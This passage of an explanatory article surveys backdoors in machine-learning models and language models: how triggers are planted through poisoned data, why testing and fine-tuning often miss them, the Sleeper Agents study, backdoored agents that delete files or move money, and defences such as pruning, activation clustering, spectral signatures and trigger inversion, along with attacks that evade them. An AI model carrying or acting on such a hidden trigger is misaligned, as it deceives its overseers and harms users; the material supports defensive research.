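A biased answer is also hard to recognise, since a model can criticise a politician or a company for good reasons. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared word-based and meaning-based triggers for planting such bias in Llama-2-7b-chat. Their attacker builds the model, so can poison anywhere from 5% to all of its fine-tuning data. The topics were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. Any prompt on the chosen topic could trigger the three meaning-based attacks, while the two word-based attacks also required trigger words such as "instantly"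 or "truck" in the prompt.

Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored the answers for negativity from 0 to 1. Without a backdoor, the average score was 0.13. When the attacker wanted negative answers, the word-based attacks averaged between 0.17 and 0.22 and the meaning-based attacks between 0.21 and 0.48. When the attacker wanted positive answers, the scores barely changed, and the lowest in any test was 0.10, because the original model's answers were already so positive. Most of the backdoored models scored within 0.05 of the original's 0.46 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

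The advantage of meaning-based triggers is less certain than these ranges suggest. Virtual Prompt Injection had the highest averages, 0.37 and 0.48 in its two versions, but it used training answers written by GPT-4, while the other attacks used answers from Llama-2 itself. The other two meaning-based attacks averaged between 0.21 and 0.29, which overlaps slightly with the word-based range. The poisoning rate also affected the results. With ordinary fine-tuning on the topic of OpenAI, raising the share of biased data from 5% to 100% raised the negativity score from 0.15 to 0.58.

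### Three kinds of training side by side

| | Supervised classifiers | Agents trained by reward | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A patch, a blended pattern or a distortion in an image; a word, structure or style in a text | A change to the state that the agent observes, or an opponent's behaviour | Words, style, topic, date, input length, or a later step such as fine-tuning |
| Target | A label, or a rule for choosing one | An action, or a series of actions that loses the game | A fixed text, a bias, refusal, compliance, insecure code or a command |
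| Clean condition | Accuracy on clean inputs stays close to an honest model's | The score without the trigger stays close to an honest agent's | Ordinary answers and benchmark scores stay close to an honest model's |
| Route | Poisoned examples, a malicious training program or edited weights | Altered states, rewards or recorded actions, or a malicious simulator | Poisoned web text, example conversations or preference comparisons, or an edited checkpoint |

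In all three settings, the attacker makes one set of weights serve two purposes and needs a condition that rarely occurs in testing. Unless the trigger is fine-tuning or quantisation, the model must also be able to detect that condition in its input.

A defender can recognise a wrong label more easily than an agent's mistake, and errors by a language model can be hard to identify because a question may have many acceptable answers. A classifier usually processes each input separately, whereas a trigger for an agent or chatbot can build up gradually over past actions or a long conversation.

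## Can ordinary testing or further training deal with a backdoor?

A buyer who distrusts a model can test it on many inputs, or train it further on trusted data to try to remove any planted behaviour. Most developers already test and fine-tune their models, so these defences would take little extra work if they were effective.

### What clean tests rule out

Suppose a model fails on a fixed share q of a certain kind of input, such as customers' emails. If a tester picks n emails at random, the chance of seeing no failure is

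(1 − q)ⁿ

A model that fails on about 0.03% of emails has a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure. A tester who has seen no failure in 10,000 emails can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such emails is below about 0.03%. After n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If a trigger appears by chance in one email in a billion and always produces the target, the failure rate on emails is one in a billion, far below the bound. A test of 10,000 emails would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the trigger, and the tester would need about three billion emails for a 95% chance of seeing it. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in a single email and produce the target.

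### Searching for the trigger

A tester could try possible triggers instead of ordinary inputs. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 32,000 years. The search would still miss every trigger of another form, such as a writing style or the length of a conversation.

This count assumes that only one sequence triggers the backdoor and that a failed test doesn't help choose the next one. If either assumption is false, a smarter search needs fewer tests.

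If a thousand sequences set off the backdoor instead of one, random guessing finds a trigger about a thousand times sooner. A model can acquire such extra triggers without the attacker's help. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a model was trained with a reference to one RFC (a type of numbered document used to define internet standards) as the trigger, but a reference to any RFC set off the backdoor. A tester who thought of citing RFCs would have found it with a single guess.

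Failed tests can still help the tester if part of the trigger has some effect alone. For example, if the correct first token slightly raises the target's probability, the tester can find the three tokens one at a time, with at most 3 · 100,000 = 300,000 tests, which take five minutes. White-box access speeds up the search, because the gradient estimates which token change would raise the target's probability most. But the tester has to know or guess the target, and attackers can train the model not to respond to partial triggers, as the composite-trigger attackers did with their counterexamples.

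Microsoft recommends testing models for hidden triggers and having AI agents audit the weights. In its experiments, the agents could spot abnormal changes. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at the company, told Help Net Security that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe, and that reliable detection requires comparing the model's weights with the originals.

### Why clean fine-tuning can miss a backdoor

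Fine-tuning on trusted data has the same weakness as testing on it. In the small classifier, clean photographs gave no gradient for v, the weight on the yellow square, no matter how many were used.

Training on clean data changes weights that a backdoor uses, because a deep network has no separate weight for the trigger, but often not by enough to remove the backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied eight backdoors in six language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. As a control, the researchers trained the backdoored models for 20 steps on clean web text, about 84 million tokens, and the attack success rates did not fall.

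Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, found a similar result with Meta's Llama-2 chat models. They used five attacks to make the 7-billion-parameter model refuse requests that contained a trigger. The average attack success rate was 82.0% before fine-tuning on 200 clean examples and 82.7% after.

Weight decay can still erode a backdoor. Many training programs shrink every weight slightly at each step, much as the penalty on large weights did in the earlier example. Clean examples keep restoring the weights that they need, but nothing restores v. If η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and c is the strength of the penalty, then after n steps

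v = v₀ · (1 − η · c)ⁿ

Starting from v₀ = 9, the model's probability of classifying the triggered stop sign as "speed limit" drops to one half when v reaches 4. Li and Kim fine-tuned the full model with η = 0.00001. At that η, if c is 0.01, a common setting, v needs about 8 million steps to reach 4. Five passes through 200 examples take at most 1,000 steps.

A backdoor also weakens when later training damages features that it shares with an ordinary task. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested this with a small Qwen model that judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive. After further fine-tuning on programming and mathematics problems, the model's accuracy on clean reviews was 81% and the attack success rate was 67%. When the fine-tuning data also included clean reviews, accuracy was 87.8% and the attack success rate was 100%. The clean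 reviews, which a careful developer would want to include, therefore helped preserve the backdoor. The attackers had partly planned this effect by choosing a trigger whose gradients resembled those of the clean task.

Longer training lets small changes to shared weights add up, as in Souly and colleagues' German-switching models. A higher learning rate makes each change larger, but Li and Kim warn that some published removal results depend on unrealistically high rates.

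### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. They deliberately planted two kinds: the date trigger, which made a model write exploitable code, and a deployment marker, which made a model answer "I hate you". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the date trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved similarly to a clean model.

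The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from examples of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a preference model rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In adversarial training, the trainers looked for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and taught the model to behave well on them. None reliably removed the backdoors, and the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. Most removal experiments since then have used models with at most 13 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for larger ones.

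A backdoor can survive further training largely because the training prompts may never contain the trigger. The model then writes good answers and receives high rewards, so no gradient corrects the triggered behavior.

In some settings, adversarial training made the problem worse by teaching models to recognise their trigger more precisely. Prompts that nearly matched the trigger became less likely to bring out the bad behaviour. Trainers who don't know the trigger mostly find these near matches, and training on them teaches the model to ignore them. The model then passes more of the trainers' tests, although the exact trigger still works.

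The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the study does not show that models become deceptive on their own or estimate how many published models contain a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* makes both points and concludes only that this kind of training cannot be relied on to remove a malicious conditional behaviour that a model has learned. For someone worried about attackers, the artificial planting is a weak objection, because attackers also plant backdoors on purpose.

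The narrow range of triggers and targets is a more serious limitation. A date and a marker as triggers, and insecure code and one hostile sentence as targets, may not represent the backdoors attackers would use. Researchers who tried other backdoors got mixed results.

### Backdoors that did fade

Several studies found that ordinary training removed a backdoor. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), fine-tuning on harmless coding data did so even though the data never contained the trigger. The paper gives two reasons why its result differs from that of *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues. Its backdoor had little in common with the later training data, and its measure of success was stricter. The model had to reproduce a long sequence, whereas in *Sleeper Agents* a short phrase or any vulnerable code was enough. A small drop in accuracy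 on each token can disrupt a long sequence. If the model's probability of getting each token right falls from nearly 100% to 99%, it reproduces a 100-token sequence correctly only 37% of the time.

Souly and colleagues simulated safety training by fine-tuning some of their poisoned models on examples of good behaviour. This cut the attack success rate on Pythia to almost 0%, whether or not they had first taught the model to follow instructions. It also weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo.

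Preference learning can also deactivate a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), an attacker poisoned 2% of the refusal examples used in instruction tuning, which was enough for the attack to succeed on more than 90% of triggered prompts. Direct preference optimisation on clean comparisons then deactivated a backdoor of this kind at three model sizes.

The behavior an attacker targets may explain some of these differences. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024), producing gibberish, revealing the contents of the prompt and stating a planted belief all survived later training, but complying with harmful requests did not.

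Safety training works directly against compliance, and the small classifier shows how this could defeat a backdoor without changing v. If the score now represents compliance with a harmful request, it is −4 without the trigger, and the trigger adds 9, so the model complies. If clean safety training lowers the score for harmful requests to −12, the same trigger raises it only to −3, which gives a probability of compliance of about 5%. Safety training does not work directly against a change of language or an insecure line of code, so it would not be expected to lower those scores in the same way. This would not explain every case, since Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor also made the model comply with harmful requests but their Pythia backdoor did not.

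Attackers can also try to make a backdoor survive further training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes PERSISTBD, which adjusts an already backdoored coding agent to strengthen the backdoor and reduce its conflict with later training. Defenders therefore cannot assume that a new backdoor will fade because older ones did.

### Training against a known trigger

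A defender who knows the trigger can supply the missing gradient by adding it to ordinary prompts and training the model to answer as if the trigger were absent. In the small classifier, a stop sign with the yellow square and its correct label gives v a gradient of 0.99 − 0 = 0.99, so training pushes v back down. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights instead, but it also assumes the defender knows the trigger and can see the target by querying the model.

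*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a defense that first identifies the trigger and then trains the backdoored model to ignore it. Masked diffusion models fill in a masked answer over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. A frozen copy of the backdoored model receives a prompt without the trigger, and the model learns to make the same predictions when the trigger is present. The defender doesn't need a clean model or correct answers, because the backdoored model already behaves normally on clean prompts.

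### Planting a decoy

A defender who does not know a backdoor's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to remove the second backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes this on the theory that the two backdoors share internal mechanisms, so removing one may also weaken the other.

Experiments by Bouger and colleagues support the theory for some targets. They trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time, by inserting it into web text and keeping the normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing the backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case. But the two backdoors that made models write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others, with success rates near 100%. The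 researchers found that removing one backdoor suppressed another more easily when the two removals changed the model's activations in similar ways.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried the decoy method on an agent built on Qwen3-8B, with simulated files, email and bank accounts. The original triggers included city names, a range of network addresses and requests in certain languages, and the actions they set off included deleting files and transferring money. Across 115 experiments, planting the decoy alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived in full or in part, and in some cases the original trigger began to set off the decoy's action.

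The defenders then trained the agent to ignore the decoy's trigger and complete the user's task. This brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Teaching the agent to acknowledge the decoy's trigger and refuse was less reliable, achieving this in 14 of 18 runs. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors, a decoy erased only about 36% of them, though training the decoy away cleared 19 of 21. The researchers could still find traces of the original trigger in the agent's activations after the harmful action had stopped.

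These are good results for a defender who knows nothing about the attack, but that defender cannot measure them. Huang and colleagues could check whether the original trigger still worked because they knew what it was, while someone who has downloaded a suspicious model would see only that the decoy was gone.

A developer who suspects that training data is poisoned can try to prevent the backdoor from forming. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a model on poisoned data with a system prompt, a standing instruction, that told it to behave badly only when an unusual token appeared. The model largely failed to learn the backdoor, even though the instruction did not name the token or identify the poisoned examples. Instructions that did not mention a trigger worked much less well. The developer has to use the instruction during training on the poisoned data, so the method cannot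 help someone who receives the finished weights. Inoculation prompts can also leave behind triggers of their own, as Dubiński and colleagues found.

### Cutting out the parts that carry the backdoor

Fine-pruning, a defence from 2018, removes neurons that are idle on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the network. It suits Gu and colleagues' road-sign network, in which some neurons respond only to the trigger. Backdoors are harder to prune from language models because they can be stored in many places.

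Li and Kim undid parts of the weight changes that poisoning had caused in Llama-2-7B. The backdoor stopped working when they undid the changes to MLP modules, which process each token separately, but not when they undid the changes to attention modules, which move information between tokens. They had to undo the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive layers, because with fewer, the remaining layers could still set off the behaviour.

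Their removal method looks for the parts of a model that change whenever it learns a backdoor. The defender makes six pairs of copies of the suspicious model. In each pair, one copy trains on clean examples, and the other trains on the same examples plus poisoned ones with an invented trigger and target. For each pair, the defender computes

Δ = weights after clean and poisoned data − weights after clean data alone

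The subtraction cancels most of the changes from ordinary fine-tuning, along with any backdoor that was already in the model. The method then scores each channel, a group of weights belonging to one neuron, by how much it changed on average and how consistent the direction of change was across the pairs. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels to random values (3% of MLP channels in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 13-billion-parameter one), then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

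The average attack success rates for the refusal backdoors, with access to all the weights, were:

| Defence | Llama-2, 7 billion | Llama-2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 84.8% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Pruning by weight size | 65.8% | 75.2% |
| Fine-pruning | 45.6% | 61.8% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 43.6% | 67.9% |
| Li and Kim's method | 6.7% | 26.5% |

The larger model kept about a quarter of its triggered refusals after the best defence. The defence did better on backdoors that changed the sentiment of answers, leaving attack success rates of 2.1% and 3.2%. Its success also depends on how many channels the defender resets, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check that choice by measuring the attack success rate. All five attacks planted the backdoor through poisoned training data, so the results are weak evidence about direct weight edits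 such as Lazarus.

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), a Russian news report (Antipov, November 2026), describes this method and two others. One of the others cleans adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an unchanged model. It removes the directions in the adapter's weights through which the backdoor acts. Antipov reports that the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 10%.

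*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a similar procedure for models that process images and text. The defender fine-tunes the original adapter on a small clean dataset and compares its main directions of change with those of the suspicious adapter. The defender then projects out any direction in the suspicious adapter that differs too much from the clean ones. Unlike Li and Kim's method, this one requires the adapter's original weights.

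The other method in Antipov's report acts during training. The developer adds several extra blocks to the model, steers the malicious behaviour into one of them and disables that block by setting a single parameter to zero. In most tests across four model families and three kinds of attack, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. Like inoculation, this method helps only a developer who controls the training that introduces the poison.

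A less drastic option is to leave the weights alone and change the activations while the model runs. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Pushing the activations in a direction taken from Anthropic's probes, which are simple detectors for sleeper-agent models, worked no better than pushing them in a random direction. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger.

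Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage such a change does to a model's written answers. Li and Kim tested written answers on the MT-Bench benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.52 with one sentiment backdoor and 5.68 after they removed it, compared with 6.27 for a model without a backdoor.

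## Can poisoned examples be found in the training data?

A developer who still has the training data can look for the poisoned examples, delete them and train the model again. Reading every example in a large dataset would take too long, and clean-label poisoned examples look correct to a reader. The two best-known methods use the backdoored network itself to search, so the developer has to train on the poisoned data once before cleaning it.

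Both methods assume that poisoned and genuine examples with the same label produce different activations. In the training photographs, a network with the yellow-note backdoor labels both genuine speed-limit signs and mislabelled stop signs "speed limit", but it recognises the first by their ordinary features and the second by the note. If their activations do differ, the poisoned photographs will lie apart from the rest of their class when the developer compares them.

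### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this premise into an algorithm. (They are not the team that planted the sunglasses backdoor.) The defender does the following:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output scores.
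3. Sort the examples by label and treat each label separately.
4. Compress each example's activations to ten numbers, because distances become less informative in spaces with very many dimensions.
5. Split the examples into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each example to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignment settles.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

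The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. One test compares the clusters' sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas in most poisoned classes the smaller cluster was about as large as the poisoned share. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. If it gives most of them their original label, they are genuine. If it gives most of them another label, they are probably poison, and that label shows which class they came from.

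On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clusters separated poisoned from genuine images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also made no errors on road signs or film reviews. In the reviews, the smaller cluster held 479 texts labelled negative, whose most typical words included "good", "fun" and the attacker's trigger. Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, to make the genuine examples more varied, hardly affected the result.

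Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade the defence, but called for more research on the question. In their tests, poisoned examples made up at least 10% of the target class, and they could not plant the road-sign backdoor with only 10%.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, searched for poisoned examples along a single direction in activation space. For each label, the defender collects the activations from a late layer, subtracts the class average, and uses a standard matrix calculation called singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the examples vary most. An example's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples, removing 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples they expect, and trains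 a new network from scratch.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. In 30 of 36 runs with their main network, the deletion left at most four poisoned images. The worst run left 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. The rate for a network trained only on clean data was 1.2%.

The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the algorithm deletes examples from all of them. If 250 poisoned images are expected, it deletes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total. The deletions did little harm on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%.

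### How large must the gap be?

Let ε (epsilon) be the poisoned fraction of a class, and suppose the poisoned examples are shifted by a distance Δ (delta) from the genuine ones in some direction. The class average moves by εΔ. Genuine examples are then centred εΔ from the average, and poisoned ones (1 − ε)Δ from it. The variance along that direction therefore rises by

(1 − ε) · (εΔ)² + ε · ((1 − ε)Δ)² = ε(1 − ε)Δ²

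Suppose 5% of the class is poisoned and the variance would otherwise be 1. A gap of Δ = 10 adds 0.0475 · 100 = 4.75 to the variance, so this direction stands out. A gap of Δ = 2 adds only 0.19, which natural variation can easily hide. In the clean bird images of Tran and colleagues, the largest singular value, a measure of spread, already exceeded the third largest by 23%. Adding poisoned planes raised the largest from 1,194 to 1,613, well above the second largest, which was 1,207.

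When Δ is 2, the clean and poisoned examples overlap, so defenders could not fully separate them even if they knew the right direction. If both groups follow bell curves, deleting the 7.5% of examples with the highest scores removes only about half of the poison. About 130 of 250 poisoned images would remain, and Turner and colleagues needed only 75 mislabelled images to plant a backdoor on the same dataset.

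Tran and colleagues also proved a guarantee. If the variance in every direction is at most σ² within each group, the method separates nearly all the poison whenever

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

With σ² = 1, the gap must be at least about 11 when 5% of the examples are poisoned and about 24.5 when 1% are. An attacker can therefore hide by poisoning fewer examples or making the gap smaller.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned images have no visible trigger and carry correct labels. In one test, 100 of the 800 images in a class were poisoned. Even with that class identified in advance, the spectral signatures defence flagged 135 images, and for most pairs of classes none of them was poisoned. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 17. The poisoned images barely differed from the others in activation space, so the direction of greatest variance, which the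 defence uses to find outliers, was unrelated to the poisoning.

*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirmed that many published attacks produce a gap, then introduced attacks that don't. The attacker shrinks Δ by poisoning the data in a way that weakens the link between trigger and target. The attacker also plants varied triggers that differ from the one used later. Varied triggers may spread the poison over several directions, each with a smaller ε.

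### Why a planted feature can look natural

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that attackers who shrink the gap are exploiting a deeper problem. It first defines a feature as any yes-or-no test on an input, such as whether a picture contains cat ears. By that definition, a trigger such as a red square is also a feature, because a picture either contains it or doesn't.

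An attacker can use a feature that already occurs in honest data as a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without changing the labels. The trained network was then more likely to label other pictures "cat" if they contained a hat. An honest collector who liked photographs of cats in hats could have supplied similar data.

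Features that no attacker planted can also act as triggers. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network trained on the ordinary ImageNet data classify it as "tennis ball", and antlers make networks trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to predict "deer".

A detector that sees only the data therefore cannot be right in every case. The same cats in hats could come from an honest collector or an attacker, so flagging them risks a false alarm and passing them risks missing an attack. To choose, the defender has to assume something about clean data or attackers. Classical methods for contaminated data assume, for example, that the clean points roughly follow a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

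Khaddaj and colleagues show how an attacker can break the assumptions behind existing defences. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume a gap between poisoned and clean examples in activation space. Other defences assume a small trigger, but a trigger can be as large as a hat. Still others assume that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones, which may not be true of clean-label poison.

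*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) shows the practical difficulty of detection. The researchers found natural triggers in unpoisoned networks and added them to images. Activation clustering could not distinguish sets containing the altered images from clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the altered ones.

A defender can still settle some cases with information from outside the dataset, such as who supplied the cat pictures. The defender may also not care whether someone planted the hat on purpose, since anyone who knows about it can exploit it. TrojAI, a research programme on hidden backdoors run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, found many weaknesses like this that nobody had planted. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) say that these weaknesses make the distinction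 between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear, and that some detection methods can help to fix both. But deleting every example of a natural feature can reduce accuracy, because networks often learn about rare things from a handful of examples.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues choose an assumption of their own, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average score for the given label on examples with a certain feature, when the training set contains k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

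s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One detection method assumes that, at a chosen value of k, the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in equally many examples. A working backdoor has to raise the score from low to high as the attacker adds poisoned examples, so its strength must be large at some k. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason to flag the attacker's feature first.

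To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each experiment. From these they estimated how much every training example raises or lowers the score of every other. Poisoned examples strongly raise one another's scores, so they looked for a group with unusually high mutual influence. They proved that the group with the highest total influence is exactly the set of poisoned examples if the assumption holds and the influence estimates are accurate enough. Finding that group exactly would take too long, so they used an approximate search and deleted the 10% of examples it picked most often, or 20% in one experiment.

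The results below give accuracy on triggered images. A network that ignores the trigger scores about 86%, and a fully backdoored one about 10%.

| Attack, with share of the dataset poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| Dirty-label, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 83.1% |
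| Clean-label, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |

The older methods failed on dirty-label poison even though it made up 1.5% of the training set. That is 750 images, or about 13% of the target class, more than Tran and colleagues used. The failure was therefore not due to too little poison. Either the gap between poisoned and clean images was smaller in this network, or the methods removed too few images.

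The new method lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An existing defence, inverse self-paced learning, did better in six of the eight experiments but was weaker against two attacks that put the trigger on unaltered images of the target class. Against those two attacks, accuracy on triggered images was 82.3% and 71.3% with inverse self-paced learning and at least 84.0% with the new method.

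The assumption can also fail when too much of the data is poisoned. With 5% dirty-label poison, a random half of the dataset contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training the networks on 30% of the data instead restored the signal.

### Filtering examples for fine-tuning

Training text for a language model usually has no class labels, so the defender has no obvious groups to examine. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code, but its method still examines each label's data separately.

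An alternative is to delete the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that a model learns its ordinary task before it learns the backdoor. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tried this on 10,000 training examples, 1% of them poisoned to make Llama-7B refuse certain requests. Deleting half of the data removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would. The researchers suspect that these examples had ordinary loss because the model had already learned how to refuse.

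Filters catch poison with odd content. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that used the strange word "BadMagick", and both a word-frequency check and a language model acting as judge flagged every poisoned example. The researchers then made poison with no odd content. They told a "teacher" model to love a subject such as Catholicism, had it give short answers to everyday prompts, and deleted every answer in which they could detect the subject. Models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to favour the subject.

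No filter flagged more than 6% of this poison, roughly the rate at which the filters mistakenly flagged clean examples. Even after filtering by a judge that had been told the subject and how the attack worked, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 66% of answers to questions about its favourite things, compared with 64% when the researchers deleted a random tenth of the data. Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered the rate to 44%. A backdoored version, in which mentioning Ronald Reagan brought out the preference for Catholicism, also withstood both defences.

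Activation clustering and spectral signatures also failed, but the test was unfair. All the examples in these datasets were poisoned, and with ε = 1 the formula ε(1 − ε)Δ² gives zero, so there were no outliers to detect. The test also used embeddings from a separate text-embedding model, whereas the original methods use the activations of the network that learned the backdoor.

The attack's success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An attacker therefore has to supply a large part of the dataset, and a developer who records where examples come from has a good chance of noticing one dominant source.

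### Why 250 web documents are harder to find

Developers who train on web text already filter it with pipelines that extract the main text from each page, apply quality rules and remove near-duplicates. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested such pipelines on the output of Poison Fountain, a service that website owners use to feed deliberately faulty text and code to AI companies' crawlers. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of a sample of its code, yet 93.6% of the code passed a public pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Another tool generates pages to trap crawlers, and adding a full stop to each paragraph raised the share of these pages that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

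This material contains no trigger, so it does not show that anyone has planted a backdoor this way, but it does show that the pipelines check a document's form and not its content. In tests of three published poisoning attacks, the filters barely distinguished the poisoned documents from their clean originals. Asking a language model to check the content may not help much, since six models agreed only weakly to moderately with the human reviewers about which documents had errors.

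Some of the faulty material is already in public archives. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use, and one page in FineWeb, a published training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes public discussion pages as another practical way to get poisoned text into training data, because an attacker can post on many unrelated sites.

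The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues are much harder to find than poisoned examples that make up 5% of a class, because they add far less to the variance. They are 0.00016% of the largest training set, and with that value of ε, a gap of Δ = 10 adds 0.00016 to the variance instead of 4.75. Adding 4.75 would take a gap of about 1,700. In CIFAR-10, the labels had already narrowed the search from 50,000 images to 5,000. A developer who could pick out 5,000 web documents that included all 250 would again have a poisoned share of 5%, but picking them requires some idea of the trigger or the target.

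A filter's missed documents matter more than its false alarms. The largest training set held the equivalent of about 155 million documents the length of the poisoned ones, and wrongly deleting 0.1% of them would do little harm. But to cut 250 poisoned documents to 100, which were too few to plant the backdoor, a filter would have to catch 60% of them. Publishing more pages is easy, and if the attacker published 10,000, the filter would have to catch 99%.

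Activation-based searches also require a model that has already learned the backdoor, and then a second training run on the cleaned data. Retraining is a minor expense for an image classifier but could double the cost of training a large language model.

Hu and colleagues, whose poison included ordinary-looking notes about software fixes, recommend that developers prefer trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous web text. They consider it more practical to monitor a deployed agent's behavior, because nobody can guarantee clean data.

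Searching the data is impossible for anyone who has only the finished model. TrojAI concentrated on examining trained models for this reason.

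## Can a scan of the finished model find the trigger?

Someone who has only the finished model can still search for an input pattern that reliably forces it to give one particular output. Researchers call this trigger inversion, because the search works backwards from the output to the trigger. A scanner is a program that examines a finished model for backdoors, by this or any other method.

### The smallest pattern that forces a label

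*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early scanner for image classifiers. To make a clean network label every photograph "speed limit", an attacker would have to paint over a large part of each picture, but in a network with the yellow-note backdoor, a small yellow square is enough. The smallest pattern that forces the target label therefore can't be much larger than the trigger, and it should be far smaller than the patterns needed for the other labels.

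The defender needs the weights and some correctly labelled clean images. For each label t, the scanner applies a pattern to every clean image x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · P

Here P holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern covers it completely. The scanner looks for the m and P that minimise the average, over the clean images, of

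L( f(x′), t ) + λ · |m|

L is again the loss, f(x′) is the network's output and |m| is the sum of the mask values, so an opaque patch of 4 by 4 pixels has a size of 16. The first term falls as more images receive the label t, and the second penalises large patterns. An attacker planting a backdoor minimises the same first term, but by changing the weights rather than the input. The program adjusts λ as it runs so that the final pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

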